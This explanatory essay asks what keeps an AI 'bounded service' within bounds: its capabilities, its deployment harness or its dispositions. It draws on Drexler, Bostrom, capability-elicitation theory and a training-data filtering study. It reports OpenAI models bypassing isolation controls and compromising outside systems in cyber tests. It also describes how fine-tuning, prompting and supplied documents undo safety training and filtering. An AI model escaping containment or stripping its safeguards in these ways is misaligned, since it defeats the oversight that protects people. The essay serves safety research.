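# What makes an AI system a bounded service: its capabilities, its deployment or its dispositions

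## What a bounded service is and where its bounds can sit

A bounded service is an AI system that delivers limited results for a given task, using limited resources in limited time. A speech transcription program, for example, takes in an hour of audio, produces a transcript at a roughly predictable computing cost, and stops. The usual wording of the idea comes from Drexler (2019), whose *Reframing Superintelligence* describes services as typically "optimized to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times".

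A bounded service is usually contrasted with an agent that pursues an open-ended goal for as long as it runs. A glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the debate about advanced AI, contrasts the AI service with "agentic AGI", an artificial general intelligence that carries out open-ended goals over an unbounded period. A service that translates a letter is finished when the translation is complete, but a system with the goal of making as much money as possible, and no end date, is never finished. It could always make more, and more computing power, access and time would all help it do so.

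An AI system can be an agent and still be a bounded service. In a 2018 talk with the same title as his report, Drexler was happy to call self-driving cars agents because they plan and make decisions, and he still counted them among the services people want. Agents of that kind pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals, such as a car trip that ends at the destination.

The definition specifies what a system delivers but not how it works internally. Drexler intended this, following the software engineering habit of describing a behaviour before asking how to implement it. The habit is a good one, but it means that two systems can deliver the same service while different things keep each of them within bounds. We need some terms to distinguish those things.

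### The parts of an AI product

Most current AI runs on neural networks, which pass information through layers of simple connected units. The strength of each connection is recorded as a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake, over a vast number of examples, so nobody writes the model's rules by hand. After training, the weights determine how the model responds to any input, and using the model doesn't change them. A developer can change them later by training the model further on new data, which is called fine-tuning.

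A general model, also called a foundation model, is trained on broad data and can perform many unrelated tasks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by more than 100 experts, developers first pre-train the model on billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They then refine it in post-training, partly by rewarding outputs that people prefer. Generality comes in degrees. The best-known general models work with language, but the report also classes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to several different tasks in biology.

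Weights do nothing until a harness feeds them an input and does something with the output. The harness is everything around the weights in a product, including prompts, input and output channels, tools, memory, credentials for logging in to other services, filters, and limits on time and spending. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a product that puts several models behind a chat window with web access and content filters. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes the relation as agent = model + harness.

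The terminology has not settled. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "scaffolding" only for the prompt, the tool descriptions and the output format, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop. In *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) use one word for all of these, because running systems keep reassembling the supposedly fixed parts. The wide sense is more useful for thinking about bounds, since a prompt and a loop can each impose one.

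The system prompt is text that the operator writes in advance and the harness places before the user's messages. It might specify the product's purpose, the tone to use and what to refuse. A tool is a function that the model can call through the harness, such as web search or access to an email account. The harness adds a description of the tool to the model's input. If the model's output contains a request in the agreed format, the harness runs the function and adds the result to the next input. This repeats until the output contains no request or the harness reaches a limit. A language model with no tools therefore cannot send an email, even if it writes a flawless request to do so.

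Product descriptions often fail to distinguish two kinds of restriction, instructions and hard limits. An instruction is stated to the model and holds only if the model follows it. A hard limit is enforced by software outside the model, so it holds whatever the model outputs. Gertler and colleagues describe an agent that does research through a web browser. Its operator instructs it to prefer primary sources and flag conflicting evidence. Separate software enforces the hard limits: it lets the agent reach only certain websites and one project folder, requires the user's approval before the agent signs in anywhere or uploads a file, and stops the agent when time runs out. If the operator only typed "visit only these websites" into the system prompt, that restriction would be an instruction, and no software would stop the agent from visiting other sites.

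A model's performance depends heavily on its harness. Gertler and colleagues collect several comparisons of the same model in different harnesses. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the computations in published research, GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness designed for the benchmark and 6.7% in a general-purpose one. Claude Opus 4.5, a much later model, scored 12% in one coding harness and 2% in another on 50 mobile-software tasks, though that comparison did not equalise computing power. For this reason, Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats any test of "an agent" as a test of the harness and model together. An article from United Nations University on governing agents adds memory, permissions and recovery procedures to what an assessor has to examine.

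The weights and the harness are not fully separate either. Developers now do some post-training with a particular harness in place, so the weights partly reflect that harness.

### Can it, may it, would it

Breaking into a server and emailing a stranger are both outside a translation service's task. We can ask three questions about any activity outside a service's task.

On the capability criterion, a system is bounded if its weights cannot perform the off-task activities in question, even with suitable inputs and tools. An off-task capability is something a model can do that its assigned task does not call for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". The CORE-Bench figures show why that qualifier is needed, since a poor score may reflect a poor harness rather than a limit of the model. Researchers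 use the word "elicitation" for the effort to get a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools or further training.

On the deployment criterion, a system is bounded if its harness lets no output have effects outside the task. The software enforces this limit whatever anyone has told the model. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) discusses this in terms of affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system. It recommends asking whether the task needs each affordance and, if so, restricting it with permissions. For instance, a service that has to read documents could have read-only access to one folder and no access to the rest of the disk.

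On the disposition criterion, a system is bounded if it does not tend to take out-of-scope actions, meaning actions that its assigned task does not authorise, even when it has the ability and opportunity to take them. Researchers often call a tendency to take such actions a "propensity".

Propensity is hard to measure. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) argues that existing tests often conflate it with capability, since a system that does not do something in a test may have been unable to do it or may have had no tendency to. The paper also argues that more capability can only help with a task, whereas a propensity can have an ideal range, with problems on either side. In translation, willingness to depart from the literal wording probably has such a range, since too little makes the prose stilted and too much changes the document's meaning.

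Three bank clerks can give customers the same service even though each is kept from robbing the vault by something different. One doesn't know how to open it, another knows how but has no key, and a third has the knowledge and the key but no intention of stealing. An AI system's bounds can likewise sit in its capabilities, its deployment or its dispositions.

European regulators make much the same distinction. According to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), developers following the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI should look for sources of risk in a model's propensities and affordances as well as its capabilities.

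A system's deployment can affect its dispositions. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised outside systems. OpenAI later built an evaluation of how often its models attack infrastructure outside their assigned scope. In preliminary experiments, the measured propensity could fall by more than a factor of 100 when the company replaced its research set-up with the harness and system prompt of a released product. Gertler and colleagues report this figure but warn that it comes from the developer and applies only to that evaluation. Even so, it suggests that a model's dispositions depend on the harness it runs in, and that a result from one harness may not hold in another.

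### Three translators

Suppose three companies sell translation from Portuguese into English, and their translations of any document are equally good. A customer who uploads a lease to any of them gets an English lease back.

Translator A runs on a network that its developer trained only on Portuguese sentences paired with their English translations. The harness splits the lease into sentences, passes them through the network and joins the results. There is no system prompt because the network takes only source text as input.

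Translator B runs on a general model and has no tools. Its harness puts a system prompt, in effect "translate this into English", before the lease, calls the model once and returns the output to the customer. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats an arrangement like this as the degenerate case of an agent, with one model call and no external action. In his talk, Drexler described a translation system as a mathematical function from one string of characters to another. From the outside, that description fits Translator A and Translator B equally well.

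Translator C uses the same general model as Translator B, with identical weights, and the same instruction to translate, but its harness adds web, mail and file access. If the model encounters an obscure term from Brazilian property law, it can output a search request, and the harness runs the search and returns the results. When the translation is ready, the model can output further requests to save it in the client's folder and mail a copy to the client's lawyer.

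| | Translator A | Translator B | Translator C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Network trained only on sentence pairs | General model | Same general model as Translator B |
| Instruction | None | System prompt to translate | System prompt to translate |
| Tools | None | None | Web, mail and files |
| What the harness passes on | Text to the customer | Text to the customer | Text to the customer, web requests, emails, changes to files |

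No test of translation quality can tell these products apart, and neither can a customer who only reads the leases.

The difference now matters in practice because of how companies build services. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading general-purpose system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars. Few companies can afford that, and most don't need to, since they can rent access to an existing model. The report gives the example of a customer service chatbot that one company designs and another company's model powers. The designing company writes a harness and may never change the weights. As a result, many products with narrow names run on a small number of general models.

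All three vendors could say "it only translates" in good faith. The vendor of Translator A would be talking about what the network has learned, the vendor of Translator B probably about the missing tools, and the vendor of Translator C about how the system behaves when it is told to translate.

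## How the original argument for AI services relied on all three bounds

The three criteria refine an older, coarser classification. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the ways a developer could control an AI far more intelligent than any person into two classes. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants to do.

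*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's summary of Bostrom's pages on capability control, describes several methods. Boxing minimises interaction between the AI and the outside world. Stunting limits the AI's abilities or the information it has. A developer can also set tripwires, which are hidden tests that shut the system down if it crosses some boundary, or arrange incentives so that the AI does best by cooperating. The companion summary, *Superintelligence 14*, covers motivation selection. Its closest method to a bounded service is "domesticity", which means giving the AI goals that limit what it tries to interfere with.

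Bostrom puts boxing and stunting in his first class, but the three criteria separate them. Boxing is a bound on deployment, because a boxed AI keeps all its abilities and one open channel may be enough to undo the box. Stunting is mostly a bound on capability, since the AI lacks those abilities even when every channel is open. Domesticity is a bound on disposition.

Bostrom knew that an AI has to interact with the world to be useful, and that stunting it enough to make it safe may leave it useless. He expected developers to combine these methods, for instance by physically containing an AI that also isn't motivated to escape. The think tank IEET also reports his point that developers would have to apply the methods before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards nobody may be able to limit it.

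Bostrom's methods are for restraining a superintelligent agent. In his 2019 report, Drexler, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, questioned whether anyone would need to build one. He proposed that developers could instead build a growing collection of services that would eventually cover nearly every task people want done, including developing new services. He called this "comprehensive AI services". The collection would be generally intelligent, although no single system in it would have to be.

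This is reassuring only if the individual services stay bounded. Drexler gives many reasons to expect that they can, drawing on capability, deployment and disposition, but he doesn't separate the three.

### The reasons Drexler gave

Drexler argues that optimising a system for efficiency narrows what it can do. To optimise a system is to adjust it repeatedly so that it scores better on some measure. If the measure favours good translations and penalises the use of computing power, any part of the network that does something other than translate is a waste, and optimisation will tend to remove it. Drexler compares this with the way a race car can't carry a load of passengers and a bus will never set a speed record. He argues that an efficient translation system will likewise never plan a vehicle's path. In section 9 of his report he states the conclusion strongly, writing that competencies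 far from a system's task "will be reliably absent".

A developer can deliberately set the penalty for using computing power higher than the cost of the electricity, to remove modelling and planning that the task doesn't need. Drexler also suggests giving a system an outside tool for part of its work, since under the right pressures a system that trains with an efficient tool won't develop the same ability internally. For example, a translation system trained with access to a dictionary service would have less need to memorise rare words.

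All of this works only if off-task capability requires extra computing power. Charging for computing power won't remove an ability that comes automatically with the ones the task needs.

Other passages are about what surrounds the network. Drexler points out that a component can't pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages, so a limit at one component's boundary also limits the components that depend on it. Digital systems keep memory separate, so a developer can let a system perform tasks without accumulating experience across them. Developers can also monitor which other services a system uses. A system that organises food production has good reason to use a delivery service, but a request to a neurotoxin-synthesis service might trigger a warning, much like one of Bostrom's tripwires.

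His description of translation as a function from string to string is also a bound of this sort, because it allows only text in and out. He says developers ordinarily limit an objective by its purpose, scope of action, allocated resources and permissible side effects, and these limits are bounds of the same sort. For example, the software in a self-driving car drives particular cars, usually on particular streets, and a future system for studying cancer would run its experiments in particular laboratories.

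Drexler combines the bounds most visibly in section 9.4, titled "Restricting resources and information at boundaries constrains capabilities". Under the capability criterion, whether that title is true depends on when the developer imposes the restriction. If the developer leaves chemistry out of the training data, the weights will hold little chemistry, but if the harness only withholds chemistry documents later, the weights still hold whatever the model learned in training. Drexler's principle is that information missing from a system's inputs "in both training and use" will be missing from its outputs. This is sound, but it combines a bound on capability, set in training, with a bound on deployment, set in use.

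The argument about disposition is a direct response to Bostrom, who had argued that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few subgoals, such as preserving itself and acquiring resources. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. It can happen even when the final goal has a narrow subject. Drexler recalls a conversation around 1990 in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, noted that converting all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery would serve the goal of playing the best possible game of chess.

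Drexler replies with another of Bostrom's ideas, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a system's intelligence puts almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. If that is right, a very intelligent system can have a goal that is limited in scope and duration, and such a system gains nothing from long-term subgoals. Google's translation system had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and acquiring more computers for next year would not improve that translation. Drexler thinks nearly all practical tasks are, or can be, bounded like this, including building, monitoring and upgrading other services.

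A time limit or a target number may not be enough, though. A participant in the discussion under *Superintelligence 14* recalls Bostrom's warning that an AI with the goal of making exactly ten paperclips might still fill the universe with computing infrastructure, because it could always use more resources to become slightly more certain that it had made ten. Drexler's answer, in section 8.4, is an objective that penalizes resource use and unintended effects that matter to people. The penalty for further checking would then soon outweigh the benefit of the added certainty.

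A harder problem is that developers write the objective but training produces the weights. Drexler's argument works only if a system trained on a bounded objective pursues only bounded goals, which is plausible for a network that turns one sentence into another. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo accepts this assumption for many services but not for an overseer that allocates work among them. An overseer would probably have to train on arbitrarily long episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans, and a system that learns to do well over a very long episode has some use for resources and for its own survival. Ngo expects that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services as well. They would then disagree about whether the divided version could compete with a single overseer.

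Ngo's reading is a useful check because he had talked with Drexler several times and revised his summary in response to Drexler's comments. He describes the services as "relatively specialised and myopic", where myopic means focused on performance in the current episode rather than over the whole future. "Specialised" is most naturally a claim about capability, and "myopic" is a claim about disposition. The phrase leaves out the limits at the boundaries. Ngo also worried that the notion of a service was fuzzy. He notes that if anything that does useful computation counted as one, each lobe of the human brain would be a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways.

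I think the 2019 argument could work without distinguishing the three bounds because they usually occurred together in the systems of the time. Translator A, the network trained only on sentence pairs, can't do much besides translate, has no channel except text and hasn't learned to pursue anything beyond the next sentence. Its developer set all three bounds by deciding to train a network only for translation.

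### Broad knowledge and a narrow task

In section 21 of his report, Drexler argues that a developer can bound a system's task without bounding its knowledge of the world. For example, translating any text as well as a human would require understanding people's motives, cultural references, sports, technical subjects and much else, and he expects strong incentives to add more such knowledge as the systems improve. Withholding knowledge is one way to restrict what a system can do, he says, but it doesn't suit a task like translation, where the restriction comes from training focused on the task.

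This does not obviously fit with section 9. A system that can translate any chemistry textbook must contain a good deal of knowledge about chemistry, and one that can translate any driving manual must contain some knowledge about driving. It is therefore unclear how competencies far from the task could be reliably absent.

Distinguishing knowledge from competence is the best way to reconcile sections 9 and 21 for a network like Translator A. A translation network may represent what a junction is well enough to choose the right English word, but nothing in its training taught it to take in a map and produce a route. Drexler allows that the scope of a system's competencies may be fuzzy, and he makes his strong claim only about distant ones, such as a vision system's ability to prove theorems.

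Section 21 still contains evidence against the cost argument. Drexler reports that Google trained a single network to translate between 12 pairs of languages. It had 278 million parameters (roughly, weights), no more than the model for a single pair, and it performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. For a customer who needs only one pair, the other eleven are off-task capabilities. They required no extra parameters and reduced quality only slightly, and later multilingual models improved on the earlier single-model results.

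He also describes Google's "mixture of experts" design, which divides a network into many specialised parts and uses only a few of them on any input. It increased a model's capacity more than a thousandfold, to 137 billion parameters, with minor losses in computational efficiency. So a network can store far more than one task needs without a matching rise in the computation required for each use. If so, penalising the use of computing power during optimisation does little to remove the excess.

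Drexler expects the parts of such a network to share knowledge across subjects. A module for translating chemistry textbooks would benefit from models trained on mathematics, and one for the history of chemistry would draw on both chemistry and general history. He predicts that developers will draw soft divisions between subjects, for efficiency rather than to restrict what any part can do. This gives up bounded knowledge as a safety mechanism for translation, leaving only a bound on deployment (the string-to-string channel) and a bound on disposition (the system's focus on its task).

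The reconciliation also depends on an incidental feature of Translator A's design, which is that its network can only output translations, so it can't use its knowledge of chemistry for other tasks. In a general language model, knowledge turns into competence rather easily, because translating a chemistry text and answering a question about chemistry use the same input and output channels, and changing a sentence in the prompt is often enough to switch between them.

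### The cost of a second task

The 2019 report came out a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early general-purpose language model. In the same month, Ngo raised an objection in which he anticipated what followed. People use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many AI services needed similar faculties, he argued, it would probably be more efficient to unify them in one system, particularly one that could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. He thought the result would be the kind of artificial general intelligence that people usually worry about, rather than a service.

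Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, quantified the efficiency point in 2023. He read Drexler's report as saying that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing power as the task allows, though he granted that Drexler may not have meant this. He argued that this practice could make sense while training budgets were tiny, but becomes extremely wasteful when adequate performance takes something like 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

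In Barnett's example, training a model from scratch costs $1 trillion for each task. The alternative is to spend $999 billion once on a general model and then $1 billion to adapt it to each task. For *n* tasks the totals, in billions of dollars, are 1,000*n* and 999 + *n*.

| Tasks automated | From scratch each time | One general model, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
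| 2 | $2,000 billion | $1,001 billion |
| 10 | $10,000 billion | $1,009 billion |

The first task costs the same with or without a general model. The second costs $1 trillion without one and $1 billion with one, and by the tenth task the total cost with a general model is about a tenth of the total without one. Barnett made up these deliberately lopsided figures for illustration, but the conclusion needs only a large shared cost and a small cost per task.

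Barnett was mainly interested in how fast automation could happen. In his example, the economy goes very quickly from automating almost nothing to being able to automate almost anything, because most of the spending comes before the first task and serves all the later ones. The example also matters for bounds, because Drexler expected cost-conscious developers to leave out off-task capabilities, whereas here a cost-conscious developer pays for many of them at once. Every service built on the model then keeps any off-task capabilities that adaptation doesn't remove.

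Drexler's mechanism still works to some extent after training. Barnett points out that general models cost more to run than specialised ones, so a developer will want to compress the adapted model as much as possible while keeping its performance on the task acceptable. He thinks translation could be done with far less computing power than the work of a chief executive, which plausibly benefits from extreme generality. Compression might therefore remove many off-task capabilities from a translation model, but only as a side effect, since the developer tests whether the compressed model still translates well and has no commercial reason to check what else it can still do.

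One reader, citing section 21, objected that Drexler had never tied narrow goals to narrow knowledge, and asked whether people were merging two separate things under the name "narrow AI". Barnett answered that he had been talking about training from scratch and the sharing of costs, and hadn't meant to say anything about how much each system would know. The question is still a good one, because "narrow AI" covers both a system with narrow knowledge, which is bounded on the capability criterion, and a system with broad knowledge and a narrow goal, which is bounded, if at all, on the disposition criterion. It also covers a system with broad knowledge, uncertain goals and no tools.

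In his own reassessment, published that year, Drexler acknowledged that he had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models showed that one general technology could provide many distinct services. He did not think this defeated his model, and argued that generality, in his phrase, facilitates specialization. Developers still specialise general models through further training on a particular field, reinforcement learning and prompts, which he said gives better performance, cheaper models and more reliable behaviour.

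Drexler hinted at this in his original 2019 report, where he suggested that developers could use the abilities of a general learning system to build compact systems without its more dangerous knowledge and goals, and that extracting skills from a trained system might be easier than learning them from experience. His reply convincingly describes how companies divide up work. As a defence of bounds, it again conflates different things, because "specialisation" can mean training a small model that has lost most of its off-task capabilities or writing a system prompt that leaves them all in place.

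### Which of the bounds survived

The capability bound failed as a prediction of what developers would build. The same general model can translate a lease and write software, and its developer trained both abilities at once. In 2023 Drexler judged that applications of language models were consistent with his section on bounded scope. That seems too generous to the claim that systems would reliably lack some competencies, although he was right that developers can still restrict the information that reaches a system. A developer who wants a model that can do only one thing can still train a small one or try to remove abilities from a large one. But this now takes deliberate extra effort, whereas Drexler had expected ordinary optimisation to produce such models.

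A system that pursues only a goal limited in time, scope and resources has little reason to seek power. Nothing about general models refutes this argument for the disposition bound, but it is now less certain that a system will pursue only such a goal. Drexler noted in 2023 that language models display intelligence without having goals of their own, yet can readily play the part of a system with bounded goals or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt. He thought that further training, human feedback and prompts for short, self-contained tasks helped to keep them focused, and he called the result flawed but bounded. The vendor of Translator B therefore needs evidence that the model will keep to the role it was given, which was unnecessary for Translator A because it had no other role to take on.

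The shift to general models weakened the deployment bound least, because that bound never depended on what the weights contain. A program with no mail channel can't send mail, whether its network was trained only on sentence pairs or on most of the public internet. But the bound does restrict less than it did. Drexler relied on the fact that a component can't use information it doesn't have, and a general model has a vast amount of information in its weights. A harness can keep a client's files from such a model but not the chemistry it learned in pre-training.

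The bound also lasts only while the vendor keeps the channels closed, and a vendor who wants a more useful product has a reason to open them, as Translator C's vendor did.

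## Bounded by what the weights can do

A bound in the weights would still hold if the vendor opened more channels. If the model behind Translator C couldn't write a convincing phishing email, connecting it to a mail account wouldn't change that. This is why Drexler's claim that a service would lack competencies far from its task was so attractive. But it is hard to say what a general model can't do. It may fail at a task with one prompt and succeed with another, and an hour of further training may enable it to do something that no prompt had elicited.

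### Succeeding if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin proposed that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They adapted this from an old analysis of human abilities, so they had to work out what each part could mean for a neural network.

They use "model" to mean only the function that the architecture and weights compute. They treat everything else that affects a test result as a background condition, including the prompt, the rule for picking the next word from the network's scores, and any content filter. They admit that this boundary is largely a convention. It is still the right convention for the capability criterion because it lets us talk about the same model in different harnesses.

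Harding and Sharadin's running example is Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If the room is badly lit, Kevin may get the vases wrong without having lost his skill. Models are at least as sensitive to their surroundings. Putting a few solved examples in the prompt, or getting the model to reason step by step, improves results on many tasks without changing the weights. Harding and Sharadin therefore require only that there is *some* set of background conditions in which the model would reliably succeed if it tried. This makes it much easier to show that a model can do something than that it cannot, because showing that it cannot means ruling out every set of conditions.

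"Reliably" rules out luck. A program that picks words at random will occasionally produce a correct proof, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once and couldn't do it again. There is no single threshold for reliability. For a harmful activity such as producing hate speech, a developer may care about any situation in which the model does it.

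"Tried" is the hardest part, since it is doubtful that a language model tries to do anything in the ordinary sense. Harding and Sharadin use a weaker definition, on which a model counts as trying to do a task when that is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing this by checking whether the output changes when something relevant to the task changes, and stays the same when only irrelevant details change.

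If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 and stay at 57 when the question is rephrased as "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that the user has told to output 57 whatever the question will also get 23 + 34 right, but its answer will stay at 57 when the numbers change, which shows that it was repeating a number and not adding. Similarly, a model that has memorised the answers to a published test will do badly on new questions of the same kind.

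The test also keeps refusals from counting as failures. A model that replies "I can't help with that" to a request for malware hasn't attempted the task, so an evaluator should set that reply aside and count successes among the genuine attempts. If few attempts remain, they provide little evidence about whether the model can do the task.

The test is hard to apply to translation because, as Harding and Sharadin note, almost any change to a source text is relevant to how one should translate it, which leaves few irrelevant changes to try. They accept that evaluators may sometimes have to look inside the network.

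The usual safety training, post-training on people's preferences, makes a model refuse many harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that this mostly changes how often the model attempts a task, rather than how well it performs when it does. The training changes the weights relatively little, the right prompt can get around it, and even harmless fine-tuning easily undoes it. By this analysis, a vendor who trained a general model to decline everything except translation would change its dispositions but leave most of its other capabilities in place.

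### Where "if it tried" breaks down

Philosophers had found a problem with conditional analyses of ability decades earlier. In an example from Keith Lehrer, someone has a pathological aversion to red candy. He would succeed in taking a piece if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his hands, but he is incapable of choosing to. The conditional is true, yet he seems unable to take the candy.

Harding and Sharadin recognize that a model could be in the same position. Suppose training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. We would probably say the training had removed the ability, yet it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried. They mention a possible fix, which is to say that a model has an ability only if some action actually available to it would lead to the result.

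In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, Kittle (2023) thinks that philosophers should abandon the conditional approach. He points out that people ascribe abilities to things that can't try, such as a particle detector that is able to detect the Higgs boson. This objection is weaker against Harding and Sharadin than against most, because their notion of trying requires an explanation of the output but no mental state. The candy case is still a problem for them.

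Another distinction from the same literature, between *general* and *specific* abilities, is more useful for bounds. A pianist on a long train journey still has the general ability to play Chopin, but she lacks the specific ability, which requires everything needed for playing to be in place, because there is no piano. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from a court and has no racquet. Kittle's example, borrowed from Whittle, is an excellent swimmer who is tied to a chair while a child drowns. He has the general ability to swim, but it would be absurd to blame him for not swimming.

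Harding and Sharadin apply this to a content filter that perfectly blocks a kind of harmful output. The model can still produce that output even though the product as a whole can't. The filter masks the ability, much as styrofoam packing keeps a crystal glass from breaking without making it less fragile. On the capability criterion, only the general ability matters. If a translation service's model could write malware but never gets the chance, then any bound on the service comes from something other than the weights.

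### A success rate and a budget

The remaining difficulty is that "some set of background conditions" sets no limit on effort. People can always search for a better prompt or train the model further. The working definition below takes its parts from these works but appears in none of them.

A capability claim specifies a task, a success rate *p* and an elicitation budget *B*. The model *can* do the task, relative to *p* and *B*, if some elicitation within that budget brings its success rate on fresh instances to *p* or higher. It *cannot* if no elicitation within the budget does so.

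The definition no longer depends on whether the model tries. A refusal means that one attempt at elicitation failed, and anyone with budget left can make another. If no effort within the budget could get the model to do the task, it would count as unable, which is the intuitive verdict in the candy case. Testing on fresh instances keeps memorised answers from counting. The task has to include what the model receives as input, because answering a question from memory is a different task from answering it with the textbook open.

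Here is an example with invented numbers. Evaluators want to know whether the general model behind Translator B can write code that exploits flaws in web servers. Suppose they know the best result available at each price:

| Elicitation | Cost | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| A plain request | $1 | 0% |
| The best prompt, with solved examples | $500 | 4% |
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 solved examples | $2,000 | 62% |

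If *p* is 50%, the model cannot do the task with a budget of $1,000 but can with $5,000. With the same weights, the service is therefore bounded on the capability criterion against someone with $1,000 and unbounded against someone with $5,000. If *p* were 3%, it would be unbounded against both.

The claim also has to specify whether *p* is a rate per attempt or per problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability *P*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*k*. At 4% per attempt, 17 attempts have an even chance of producing a working exploit. An attacker can tell which attempt worked because he gains access to the server, so a low rate per attempt may not protect anyone. The same 4% rate would be of little use to a customer who needs a single lease translated.

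Which budget matters depends on the kind of access someone has. A customer of Translator B can only change the input text, while someone who has downloaded or stolen the weights can fine-tune them.

Strictly speaking, fine-tuning produces a new model, and Harding and Sharadin treat it that way. But they add that if a little training produces a skill, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had it, and they suggest measuring how hard a capability is to elicit by how much fine-tuning it takes. Without a limit on fine-tuning, almost any network "can" do almost anything its size allows, because anyone could overwrite the weights and train a new model from scratch. The useful comparison is between the training needed to elicit a skill and the training needed to teach it to a model that never had it.

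A current dispute among researchers looks less deep in these terms. They disagree about whether reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, gives it new capabilities or only brings out those it had. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the capabilities are new, because gains on single steps compound over a whole problem. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem about 17% of the time.

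They tested this by training models for 100 steps on single-operation problems, using four algebraic systems presented in unfamiliar form, and then giving them problems with two to five operations. They report that the models could then solve multi-step problems they couldn't solve before, and that the product of the single-step success rates predicted performance well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. They think a model that fails despite exhaustive sampling lacks the capability. Someone on the other side could reply that a capability that appears after 100 steps of training on single operations was nearly there already. With *p* and *B* specified, both sides can agree that the original model couldn't solve these problems on a budget of repeated attempts but could on a budget that included a short training run.

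### Ways to make a capability absent

A capability is most securely absent when the system's type of output rules it out. A network that can output only the ten digits can't write a phishing email, whatever the prompt. Someone would have to replace its output layer and retrain it. This doesn't help much with language models, because emails, computer code and laboratory instructions are all text.

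Size is a cruder limit, because a developer who shrinks a network doesn't choose which skills it loses. A small network can store and compute less than a large one, so some tasks will be beyond it, but Google's network for 12 language pairs shows how much a small network can learn.

Developers can also leave material on a particular subject out of the training data. This is more selective, because the model can still learn about everything else. Testing it properly is expensive, because it requires training a model from scratch without the material, and preferably a second model with it for comparison.

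### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, did this for knowledge related to biological weapons. They focused on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Existing safeguards for these models are added after pre-training, and attackers can consistently undo them with at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning.

The team trained several models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). It trained one on unfiltered data. For the others, a program flagged documents containing two or more terms from a list of suspicious keywords. It flagged about 8% of the pre-training documents. In the stricter version of the filter, the team discarded all of these. In a more lenient version, a small language model reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage of training and restored some of them.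 Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but stand in for dangerous knowledge. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing among four options. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the filtered models scored no better than chance. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated subjects.

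The team also fine-tuned the models for about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best available post-training safeguards. In another test, the team fine-tuned models on ordinary encyclopedia text that wasn't specifically about biology. Circuit breaking, the leading post-training method, scrambles the network's internal processing of dangerous material. It quickly stopped working under this training, while the filtered models knew as little as before. This is good evidence that circuit breaking had hidden the knowledge, whereas filtering had kept the models from learning it.

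The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, or 34 chip-hours. If renting such a chip costs a few dollars an hour, that is on the order of $100, not counting the work of collecting the text. The attack used about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. The result is a large improvement on earlier methods, but it supports "cannot" only for quite a small budget *B*. Ten or a hundred times as much training might well teach the missing material, and the experiment didn't measure how much would be needed.

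The bound also failed completely against a much easier method, which was to put the information in the prompt. The team took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI system write a question about each that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Models with circuit breaking did badly even then, because circuit breaking interferes with using the information as well as recalling it. No combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied abstracts together.

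Under the definition, answering from memory and answering with the relevant document at hand are separate tasks. The filtered model is bounded on the first up to at least the budget that the team tested, but it isn't bounded on the second for any budget that covers a search. Filtering removed facts but left the general ability to read and apply them, so a harness with web access, like Translator C's, could give the model back much of what the developer had removed.

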